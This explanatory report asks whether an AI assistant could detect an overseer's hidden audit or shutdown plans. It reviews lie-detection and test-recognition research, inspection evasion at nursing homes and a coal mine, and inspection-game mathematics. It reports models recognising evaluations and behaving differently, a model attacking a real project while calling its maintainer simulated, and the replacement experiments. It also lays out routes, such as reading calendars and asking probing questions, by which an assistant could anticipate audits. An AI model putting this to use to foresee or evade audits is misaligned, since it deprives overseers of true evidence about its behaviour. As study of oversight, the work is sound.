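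The concealed-information test is a more serious possibility, because it measures recognition and so would work on someone who felt no guilt. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2011) had 12 people plan a mock terrorist attack and another 12 plan a holiday. Everyone then viewed a series of words, some of which named details of the attack, while electrodes recorded the P300, a brain response that is larger when something stands out as meaningful. The test identified all 12 attack planners when the researchers knew the details in advance and 10 of 12 when they did not, with no false alarms.

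An assistant could imitate this by mentioning several dates and checking which one the overseer reacted to. It could do so without knowing the right date and without the overseer lying. But measuring the P300 requires scalp electrodes and many repetitions, and the participants had just made their plans and sat still for the test. With a webcam, the assistant would have to rely on changes in pulse or expression, which are much noisier. It would also have to repeat the dates many times in an ordinary conversation, and the overseer would probably wonder why. The overseer might also react to a date for another reason, such as a dentist's appointment or a child's birthday.

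## Language models as lie detectors

A language model can judge people's words, which an assistant already has, whereas the polygraph and the border kiosks measured their bodies. Some specialists who reject body-language cues still consider certain verbal cues reliable. Current models also follow a conversation far better than the word-counting programs earlier researchers used. To test whether this has made lies easier to detect, researchers need statements they know to be true or false, and these are hard to get.

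### How the datasets establish the truth

Most studies reuse a handful of public datasets. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested language models on three of them. One contains 121 video clips from courtroom trials, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. Another, MU3D, has 320 videos of people describing someone they like or dislike, honestly in half and dishonestly in the rest. The third has 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them real reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and half invented by paid writers.

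The courtroom clips are labelled deceptive if the trial ended in a guilty verdict and truthful if it ended in an acquittal or the defendant was exonerated. These labels can be wrong because guilty defendants also say many true things and juries make mistakes. Jurors may also convict a defendant partly for seeming unconvincing, so a model could score well by recognising people who make a bad impression. The recordings are public, so a large model may also have read about a case and its verdict in training.

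A model can also predict the label from the speaker's identity. If a defendant appears in several clips with the same label, a model trained on some of them can recognise the face or the courtroom in the others. Miah and colleagues used stratified cross-validation, which balances truths and lies across the test rounds but doesn't by itself prevent one speaker's clips from appearing in both the training and test data. Recognising the speaker is much less useful in MU3D, where the same people both lie and tell the truth.

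In the hotel reviews, a model can learn to distinguish paid writers from real guests without learning anything about lying, because the invented reviews resemble each other. When Miah and colleagues searched for the ten reviews most similar to an invented one, about seven were also invented, compared with the five expected by chance. In the courtroom and MU3D transcripts, the split was about even.

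*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on detecting lies from text. About a quarter of them used these hotel reviews, and only 12.5% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video.

### Results on text, audio and video

Miah and colleagues tested some models *zero-shot* (with instructions but no examples) and others *few-shot* (with up to ten labelled examples in the prompt). They also fine-tuned several models. The table shows accuracy; guessing would average 50%.

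| Model and input | Courtroom | MU3D | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text, few-shot | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, text, few-shot | 71.7% | 57.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1, text, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2, text, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa (2019), text, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| MERaLiON, audio, zero-shot | 66.9% | 49.1% | – |
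| Qwen2-VL, video, zero-shot | 51.2% | 50.3% | – |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text, zero-shot | 63.6% | 52.5% | – |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text, fine-tuned | 71.9% | 56.3% | – |
| Small network trained on video | 82.1% | 54.1% | – |

The few-shot results somewhat overstate accuracy, because each is the best of several set-ups. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.7% on the courtroom clips and 53.2% on MU3D.

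Models were most accurate on the datasets whose labels are easiest to guess from cues unrelated to lying. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 29 points on the hotel reviews and by less than one point on MU3D. Gemma and RoBERTa learned something from the MU3D transcripts, so the wording of a lie carries some information. Even so, the best of them misclassified one video in three.

The small video network's drop from 82% on courtroom clips to 54% on MU3D has two plausible explanations. Miah and colleagues think that unrehearsed lies in court show in the face and body, whereas MU3D's speakers could mask such signs. The network may also have recognised defendants or courtrooms. A test in which no speaker appeared in both the training and test clips would help to settle this.

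The larger video models had trouble even detecting the behaviour. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one speaker as making "minimal hand gestures" in a clip that human annotators had marked for complex hand movements. Miah and colleagues attribute this partly to how few frames these models process, two per second for Qwen2-VL and 16 per video for LLaVA.

Models also often gave poor reasons for their verdicts. In MU3D, Llama cited vagueness 16 times and called the speaker a liar each time, but the speaker was telling the truth in 11 of those cases. People are often vague when they talk about their friends or type quick instructions to an assistant.

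### A model trained to explain its verdicts

In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these weaknesses with special training. Their model first lists visual and vocal cues, such as a shift in gaze or a tremor in the voice, then reasons about them and gives a verdict. They tested it on MU3D, on the laboratory dataset Bag-of-Lies and on DOLOS, a collection of 1,675 game-show clips.

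| Model | DOLOS | Bag-of-Lies | MU3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.1% | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| DeceptionX | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.6% |
| DeceptionX, trained only on the other two datasets | 58.4% | 56.3% | 56.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year and a half after GPT-4o, was only two to three points more accurate. DeceptionX did better than both, but on average it lost about half of its advantage over guessing when the type of video was new. On DOLOS, always answering "deceptive" would be right 54% of the time. On MU3D, DeceptionX was less accurate than Miah and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that read only the transcript, although the two papers may have split the data differently.

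Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the evidence that DeceptionX lists matches their reference annotations. The evidence scored 79 out of 100 on MU3D, but only 61% of the model's verdicts there were right. The model can therefore describe a sideways glance correctly and still be wrong about whether the speaker is lying, which is unsurprising because such cues are weak. A user who reads the explanation might trust the verdict more than they should.

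### Why training on one kind of lie doesn't help with another

An earlier experiment suggests why detectors do badly on unfamiliar material. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 on true and false statements about opinions, memories and future plans. They tested the model on the same kind of statement it had been trained on, and then on each kind after training it on the other two.

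| Kind of statement | Accuracy, same kind | Accuracy, new kind | Average words, true | Average words, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% | 67 | 51 |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% | 270 | 241 |
| Plans | 71.5% | 55.7% | 47 | 54 |

The model did little or no better than chance on a new kind of statement. The last two columns show part of the reason. True opinions and memories were longer than false ones, but true plans were shorter, so a model that had learned to classify short statements as false would make systematic errors with plans. Similarly, concrete language was more common when memories and plans were true and when opinions were false.

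Training on all three kinds together solved the problem for those three, with an overall accuracy of 79.3%. A company could therefore train one model on many kinds of lies. But it would need examples of people hiding a shutdown from an AI system, and hardly any exist.

In their 2026 review, Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 text-based detectors and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, adjusted to equal numbers of truths and lies. This is close to the roughly 70% that trained people achieve when they score statements by hand for features such as sensory detail. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points on average, and only 24% of the models had been tested this way.

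The type of model made little difference. Fine-tuned transformers such as BERT were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical models, while large language models were 1.2 points less accurate. Loconte and colleagues suspect an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%, but their evidence on large language models comes from only 12 reports, most of which used prompting without further training, and their literature search ended in March 2025.

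More recent work has not exceeded the accuracy ceiling, though it doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports 78% accuracy for a newer model fine-tuned on the same collection of memories, slightly below the 2023 result. The detector became much less accurate when people rewrote statements from that collection to mislead it.

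A stronger model should be better at noticing that two statements conflict or that a claim is implausible. It may have less of an advantage when someone says they like a colleague, because the sentence contains nothing to check. If a true and a false statement use nearly the same words, even a stronger model has little in the wording to tell them apart.

An average detector would still be of limited use to an assistant. If it correctly classified 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths, a flag would multiply the odds that a statement was a lie by 2.9. If one statement in 200 were a lie, about 1.4% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

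### Too trusting or too suspicious

Average accuracy can hide a strong tendency to give the same answer. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. The experiments varied the subject and length of the recordings, whether the model got video or only sound, the share of liars, and the persona the model was told to adopt.

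The model did best on statements about friends, with an accuracy of 57.7%. According to the preprint version, it judged about 72% of those statements to be true, but when people denied cheating under interrogation, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Michigan State University, reports that in one of the experiments the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

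The model catches most lies because it flags most people, including honest ones. It flagged 85.8% of liars and 80.5% of honest people, so a flag raised the odds of a lie by less than 10%. If one statement in 200 were a lie, the model would flag about 805 of every 1,000 statements, of which only four would be lies. Flagging so many honest people also explains the preprint's lowest accuracy, 15.9%, which occurred when the share of liars was realistic.

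Higley reports over 19,000 AI participants, but all of them were Gemini 1.5 Flash with different personas. The large number makes the results for that model more precise but doesn't show how other models behave. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, fast model for its time, and no one seems to have repeated the 12 experiments with a 2026 model.

Studies with other models mostly found that the models were too trusting. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that language models judged 67% to 99% of statements to be true, depending on the prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless the researchers asked it to judge whether a statement was true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that models trained to reason before answering trusted statements less than other models did, but still more than people did. OpenAI's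 o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truths but poor at recognising lies.

These findings are consistent if models judge whether someone is lying largely by the setting, since an interrogation about cheating suggests guilt and a chat about friends doesn't. An assistant helping with everyday work would then probably believe its overseer even if an audit was planned, while one told to look for signs of a hidden audit might find them in every conversation.

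### Withholding information

An overseer with a secret can usually leave something out instead of lying. Most of the datasets contain no examples of this, because they only distinguish true statements from false ones. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces InfoCon, a test that does include such omissions. It contains 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds, from 15 films and 151 sessions of Werewolf, a social-deduction game in which players hide their roles from each other.

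Each clip has one of six labels. The two closest to the overseer's situation are *selective withholding*, where someone gives true information but deliberately leaves out an important part, and *inadvertent leakage*, where someone accidentally reveals a secret. The others are full disclosure, fabrication, evading a question and countering an accusation. In one example, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell but doesn't say what it is.

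AI agents assigned the labels using the whole film or game and a separate source such as a screenplay or the players' true roles. Two graduate students who saw the same material agreed with 86% of the labels in a sample of 100. The models under test saw only the short clip. This is a fair test of how much a brief moment reveals, but it puts models at a disadvantage compared with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

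Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video and sound, performed as follows on the 4,022 test clips, before and after training on InfoCon.

| Label | Share of test clips | Sensitivity before / after | Precision before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective withholding | 21% | 47% / 16% | 24% / 61% |
| Inadvertent leakage | 5% | 22% / 0% | 6% / 0% |

Before training, 24% of the clips the model flagged for withholding contained it, compared with 21% of all clips. After training, a flag raised the odds that a clip contained withholding nearly sixfold, but the model missed about five in six cases. It also stopped recognising any leaks. Leaks made up less than 1% of the training clips, but withholding was common, so Bian and colleagues conclude that a shortage of examples can't fully explain the model's poor performance on both. They suggest that recognising either behaviour requires a finer grasp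 of what the speaker knows and intends.

Even the trained model's success at detecting withholding may not carry over to real secrets. Well over half of the clips come from films, where the actor is hiding nothing and may be making the character's concealment visible to the audience. If someone were withholding something important in one clip out of 200, about 3% of the trained model's flags would be right at its measured error rates.

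Bian and colleagues also tried Qwen3-Omni on the 121 courtroom clips. Its accuracy was 53% without extra training and 62% after training on InfoCon, a difference of 11 clips. They take this as evidence that the training taught the model something general about deception. It may have, but the courtroom labels are too unreliable and the sample is too small for us to be confident.

### True and false intentions

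A person who conceals a planned shutdown by talking normally about next week may be lying, and the lie would be about the future. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag, Erik Mac Giolla and others have studied such lies since about 2010, with airport security in mind. In a typical experiment, some participants plan a harmless errand such as a shopping trip. Others plan a mock crime and prepare the shopping trip as a cover story. An interviewer stops both groups before they act and asks what they are about to do.

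The idea is that people who intend to do something picture it in more detail than people who have only invented a plan. But the difference should be smaller than for past events, because even honest people imagine the future less vividly than they remember the past.

Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, summarise mixed results. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that truth tellers said more about how they would carry out a plan, while liars said more about why. Vrij and colleagues found that airport passengers who lied about their trip were less plausible and contradicted themselves more, but gave just as much detail as those who told the truth. Jupe and colleagues found that false plans contained fewer checkable details.

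Unexpected questions have given inconsistent results. Sooniste, Warmelink and their colleagues found that truth tellers answered them in more detail than liars, but Fenn and colleagues, and another study by Kleinberg's group, found no difference. The typing experiments on false identities used unexpected questions with one correct answer, such as the right zodiac sign, whereas a question about next Saturday has no correct answer yet, and an honest person may not have thought about it either.

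Kleinberg and colleagues removed the interviewer and ran the experiment online, just before a weekend. Participants picked activities from a list of 31 and marked which ones they were planning. Truth tellers wrote about a real plan. Liars had to write convincingly about an activity they had said they were not planning, such as going to a wedding. Another group did the same for the previous weekend. Everyone first read a long, detailed example on a different topic, to encourage truth tellers to give more detail.

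A model using word categories and named people, places and times classified more than 80% of the participants correctly, but its accuracy fell to 63% on a new sample. By the conversion in Loconte and colleagues' 2026 review, the effect size (*d*) fell from about 1.7 to 0.7, which is still larger than that of most individual cues to deception. However, if a detector with 63% accuracy does equally well on lies and truths, its verdict of "lie" multiplies the odds of a lie by only 1.7.

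Liars mentioned more people and places than truth tellers in both experiments, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues think that liars over-prepare their stories. Building a detector on this finding would be risky, since a different cue, the mention of specific times, failed to replicate in the ferry experiment.

Later models did only slightly better on a larger collection of 1,640 true and false plans. A simple statistical model reached 69%, a model based on BERT 70.6%, and FLAN-T5 72.3% after training on all three kinds of statement. FLAN-T5 did worst on plans, which are the kind most relevant to a shutdown. There appears to be no comparable test with a 2026 model.

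### An assistant that talks to the same person every day

The false plans in these studies averaged about 50 words, and their writers knew that they had to convince someone. An overseer's messages are usually shorter and mostly about the task. An overseer can also talk about real plans. If the team intends to fix the login page on Thursday, the overseer can describe that work sincerely and in detail without revealing an audit on Friday.

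An assistant has some advantages that the experiments don't test. It can ask follow-up questions and choose when to ask them. It can also compare answers given months apart, and contradictions were among the cues that distinguished lying passengers at the airport. Language models are well suited to finding contradictions in long records, but no dataset described here tests this, because each item is a single statement or a short clip. An overseer who keeps up a detailed cover story for months would therefore be more likely to be caught than the results for single statements suggest.

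The assistant can also find out later whether a plan went ahead, which gives it a kind of label that the courtroom clips lack. But most plans that fall through were honest. Suppose an overseer mentions 1,000 plans over several years, and 200 are dropped for ordinary reasons while five are cover stories. A model trained to predict which plans will fall through would learn to recognise overoptimistic schedules, because cover stories would be only about 2% of the failures it was trained on.

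Follow-up questions could also make the overseer suspicious, and they would reveal nothing if nobody had told the overseer about the audit.

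## What models infer from written context: recognising a test

An assistant that learns nothing from its overseer's face, voice or conversation can still draw inferences from its instructions, the files it works on and the output of the commands it runs. Most research on what models infer from such material is about whether they can tell a test from ordinary use. *Test recognition*, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, matters to overseers because a test is a kind of audit, and a model that recognises one may behave differently during it.

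### Telling tests from ordinary use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked nine leading models which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

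Li and colleagues then built an updated benchmark with 746 transcripts and tried it on 12 models. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether it came from a test suite or a production system. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. The models did about as well as polygraphs in the laboratory, for which the National Research Council found a median of 0.86, and far better than the stress detectors did in real offices.

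Some of this accuracy may come from features that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the ordinary ones, so simply labelling every chat a test would give an AUC of 0.60. The assistant's writing style also affected the judgements. When six models judged one another's real coding sessions, none of which were tests, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as most like ordinary use. Which model wrote the assistant's replies explained 11% of the variation in scores.

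The answers also depended on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two professional-task benchmarks, it almost never said the aim was to measure a model. But when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Both answers are reasonable, because good benchmarks use tasks that somebody might really want done.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly.

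### How often ordinary conversations look like tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how many ordinary conversations OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would mistake for tests, which an AUC doesn't show. They had separate copies of the model classify transcripts of real ChatGPT conversations and of tests. They also searched the model's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested or overseen. The last column of the table applies their results to a case in which one conversation in 200 is a test.

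| Sign of test recognition | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use | Odds of a test multiplied by | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "test" when asked directly | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 18–19 | 8–9% |
| Reasons about oversight, unprompted | 62–76% | 0.12% | 516–634 | 72–76% |
| Reasons that it is being tested, unprompted | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | 67–1,489 | 25–88% |

The last two rows cover only alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

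When asked directly, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test, but at this base rate more than nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. Unprompted, it did not suspect most of the tests, but the suspicions it did raise were much stronger evidence of a test.

The tests were easy to recognise, though. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork, since an exam question looks much the same whether a researcher or a pupil pastes it in.

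The false-alarm rates might also differ in workplace use. Williams and colleagues left business accounts and coding sessions out of this comparison, and an office assistant may get fewer exam questions than ChatGPT does.

### Tests made from real work

Tests are much harder for models to recognise when they consist of real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, cut them off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.2 write the next reply. On all three measures, the rate of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in ordinary use.

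They also tried this with their own employees' coding sessions, where an agent may run hundreds of commands. Another model simulated the results of those commands, using a copy of the code and records of earlier results. GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

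The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a similar result with Anthropic's models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code and reran them in a simulated environment. They showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

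The same models were much better at recognising scenarios that tested whether they would sabotage safety research. Their reasoning often mentioned that the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish cues in the *environment*, such as an implausible command result, from cues in the *task*. Better simulation can remove environment cues, but a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever someone gives it an unusually dangerous task.

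An overseer can therefore test how an assistant handles routine work by giving it routine work, which will contain little evidence of a test. An audit of finished work is even harder to recognise, because the overseer can read the logs without adding anything to the conversation. But these results come from models that are no longer the strongest, and the possibility of a test comes up more often in the output of newer ones.

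### What 96% measures

In UK AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest figure so far (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

This figure measures sensitivity, because all the cases were tests. Measuring accuracy would also require the rate of the same suspicion in ordinary use. The nearest figures are for OpenAI's models. One is the 0.018% for GPT-5.2. Another is the 0.76% that OpenAI reported for its internal use, but it covers a slightly different belief, that the model is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites this second figure.

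The table shows what the 96% would mean at these and other rates, again if one conversation in 200 is a test.

| Suspicion in ordinary use | Suspicions that would be right |
|---|---|
| 0.018% | 96% |
| 0.76% | 39% |
| 5.38% | 8% |
| 96% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the suspicion carries no information, and the model is right exactly as often as the base rate.

A model that mentions the possibility of a test may also not believe it is in one. Souly and colleagues found that models which mentioned a test often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real. How often researchers find suspicion also depends on how they look for it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs while it worked, but identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked afterwards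 what the exercise was for.

Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower than AISI's because it counts only transcripts in which test awareness seemed to shape a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, quotes the company's account of the method. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more met the standard for shaping a choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

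Looking inside the model helps because, as Anthropic had found, Mythos 5 did not always say when it recognised a test. But the 43% again comes only from tests. It also leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised the test without acting on it, so it doesn't show how often the model recognised a test. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

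### Mistaking real people for part of a test

Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. During a cybersecurity test by AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project unrelated to the exercise. The project's maintainer was a real person, but the model described them as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the situation without internet access and asked the model whether the maintainer was real. The most common bad argument for a simulation in its answers was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many real projects have one. Another that sometimes appeared was that the dates were in 2026, although that was the current year.

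Every invalid argument the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. That conclusion would have made the attack acceptable, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model's goal of completing the task influenced its conclusion. If they are right, a model's statement that it is in a test is not always its best estimate, and counting such statements may be a poor measure of how well it can recognise tests.

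In other cases, the written context was wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

### Plans that are already in writing

A system needs some inference to recognise a test from its format, but hardly any to learn of a plan it can read about. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), a set of experiments in which models worked with the e-mail of fictional companies. Some of the messages disclosed a plan to replace the model.

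The researchers measured how the models behaved after reading the messages, not whether they could predict their replacement, so the experiments give no accuracy figure for prediction. The models needed no information about anyone's mood, pulse or typing because the plan was in the messages.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had chosen what the models would read, whereas in a real company the relevant message might be one of thousands, or in an account the assistant can't open. A model might also suspect that such a convenient discovery was part of a test. Souly and colleagues found some support for this, since the preview version of Opus 4.5 generally became more suspicious when a scenario involved research that would change or replace the model.

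This is a serious objection to using the experiments to predict how models would behave in a real company, but a much weaker one to the idea that an assistant could learn of a plan by reading about it. Companies announce software replacements by e-mail, and they increasingly let assistants search their mail and calendars. In the research on screen activity, too, a model was most confident about what it had read in plain words.

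A calendar entry such as "audit of the coding assistant, Thursday at ten" shows both what the overseer intends to do and when. The entry could be out of date or refer to a different assistant, but it is still far better evidence than anything a camera or smartwatch could provide.

If the compliance department has put the date in a shared calendar, the assistant may read about the audit before the overseer learns of it. Keeping the date private depends on which documents the assistant can open, unless nobody has written the date down or nobody has chosen it yet, as with a random draw on the day.

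## Unannounced inspections and what they teach about keeping a plan

Government inspectors have tried for decades to keep inspection dates secret. In two well-documented American cases, the people being inspected had some warning without studying any inspector's face or voice. Nursing homes could estimate the date of the next inspection from the date of the last one. At a coal mine in West Virginia, staff sent a warning underground once the inspectors had arrived.

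### Nursing homes that could guess the date

US law requires states to inspect nursing homes without notice, at least once every 15 months and every 12 months on average. A 1987 law set a fine for anyone who tips off a home. In *California Nursing Homes* (1998), the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that many homes could predict the timing anyway, because inspectors came in the same month every year and sometimes in almost the same week. At two homes that GAO staff visited, managers had prepared for the inspectors, for example by getting a room ready. California officials then checked their schedules and found that some homes' inspection dates had varied by no more than a week or so over several cycles. A home that was usually short of staff could bring in extra people when it expected an inspection.

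From 1999, the federal government told states not to inspect a nursing home in the same month as the year before. In July 2003, the GAO reported that little had changed. It counted an inspection as predictable if it came within 15 days of the anniversary of the last one or within a month of the 15-month limit between inspections. By that standard, 34% of the latest inspections were predictable, compared with about 38% of the previous ones. The share ranged from 10% in Michigan to 83% in Alabama.

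The national figure is less damning than it looks. If a state drew each date at random from the period between nine and 15 months after the last inspection, about a third of its inspections would count as predictable, because about two of those six months fall within the GAO's definition. Alabama's 83% is far above that, whether because of habit or because its inspectors were running late. Under the narrower definition the GAO used in 2005, which covered only the anniversary, the predictable share rose from 13% to 14.5% in three years, still below the 17% or so that a random draw from the same six months would give.

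Both definitions leave out a fact more useful to a home, that it was fairly safe from inspection for the first nine months after its last one. Federal officials told the GAO that avoiding the anniversary while keeping the 12-month average would require more inspections in those early months, which states had no funding for. In 2004 the government had introduced scheduling software with a feature meant to make dates less predictable, but the state officials the GAO asked about it were unfamiliar with that feature.

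### What homes do when they feel safe

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) uses daily payroll records, patient assessments and deaths to study how nursing homes behave between inspections. About 74% of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The risk of another inspection was close to zero just after one had taken place and rose sharply after about 35 weeks. Staffing and care followed the same cycle, and patients were more likely to die when the risk of inspection was low. The researchers found that homes were mostly responding to this general risk, not to tip-offs about exact dates.

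In a model of how homes decide how much effort to make, the threat of inspections saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would increase that by 10%, or nearly 90 lives, about the same gain as from 10% more inspections. This is because effort rises quickly when the risk of inspection goes from nothing to something and more slowly after that, so a modest risk every week achieves more than a high risk in a few weeks. The drawback is that regulators would have 2.7% less information about the quality of homes in an average week. These figures come from a simulation, since no state has tried fully random timing, but the cycle in staffing and deaths comes from real records.

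Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nearly all of the homes' responses to an inspection disappeared as soon as it ended. The resulting ratings therefore probably overstate how good the homes normally are. Even so, patients admitted to higher-rated homes were less likely to die, so the ratings still predicted which homes were better. Similarly, an audit that AI systems expect might be good enough to compare two systems, if both anticipate it about equally well, but a poor guide to how either normally behaves.

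### Warnings underground at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, found that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, regularly warned miners about inspections. Dispatchers testified that managers had told them to alert the miners underground when inspectors arrived on the property, and had said there would be consequences if they didn't. Miners could then fix or hide hazards before the inspectors reached them. The operator also changed the ventilation in the areas where inspectors planned to go.

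According to the Press Herald, such a warning could give miners from 10 minutes to more than an hour, because inspectors had to travel thousands of feet underground. That is enough time to correct the airflow or deal with a disabled methane monitor. A randomly chosen date would not have helped, because the warning went out after the inspection had begun.

MSHA responded by trying to stop the warnings from getting through. Its staff took over the phone lines at four mines in Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia before anyone could announce their arrival, International Coal News reported. Giving advance notice was already illegal, but penalties alone had not stopped it. Inspectors who visited 57 mines two weeks after the explosion found at least two cases. In 2012, after the superintendent of the mine that exploded had admitted to conspiring to give advance notice, the Department of Labor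 said the practice was still too common.

The operator also showed inspectors the required safety records while recording some of the hazards only in its internal production and maintenance records. A surprise visit does little to expose that kind of concealment. Auditors of an AI system would have the same problem if they relied on the system's own account of its work, so they need logs that a separate program writes and the system can't edit.

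### The inspection game

Mathematicians have studied these situations since the 1960s as *inspection games*. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, builds on a model by Dresher, which Maschler extended in 1966. The simplest version covers a single day. A violation gains *g* if the inspector stays away and costs *L* if the inspector comes, while obeying the rules is worth zero. If the probability of an inspection is *p*, a violation is worth on average:

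(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

A violation breaks even on average when the daily chance of inspection, *p*, equals *g* / (*g* + *L*), where *g* is the gain if no inspector comes and *L* is the loss if one does. At any higher rate, a violation loses on average. If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, the inspector has to come on more than 10% of days for this to happen.

The inspector doesn't need to hide this rate. In von Stengel's account, if both sides choose simultaneously, the inspected party still breaks the rules some of the time. But if the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule, an approach Maschler called "inspector leadership", the inspected party obeys while inspections remain, and the inspector does better. The overseer of an AI system could likewise announce that it will audit on 10% of days, chosen at random, and keep only the result of each day's draw private.

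Real inspectors also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes versions of the game in which an inspector can overlook a violation or raise a false alarm. If inspectors miss half of all violations, inspections have to happen twice as often to be a deterrent, so the required rate in the example rises from 10% to 20%.

### What a signal does to the required rate

Suppose the inspected party has a detector that uses some signal to flag a coming inspection, with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*. The party can then break the rules only on unflagged days. To prevent this, an inspector has to make violations unprofitable even on those days.

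A fraction *p* × (1 − *s*) of all days are quiet but bring an inspection that the detector missed. A fraction (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) are quiet and bring no inspection. Violations on quiet days stop paying when the losses on the first kind of day equal the gains on the second:

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *g*

Dividing both sides gives the required odds of an inspection:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*g* / *L*) × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*)

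With no signal, the last factor is 1 and the odds are 1 to 9, which is an inspection rate of 10%. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 20% false alarms makes the last factor 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, so the inspector has to come on 4 days out of 13, or about 31%. With 54% sensitivity and 46% false alarms, the factor is 0.54 / 0.46, or about 1.17, and the required rate is about 11.5%.

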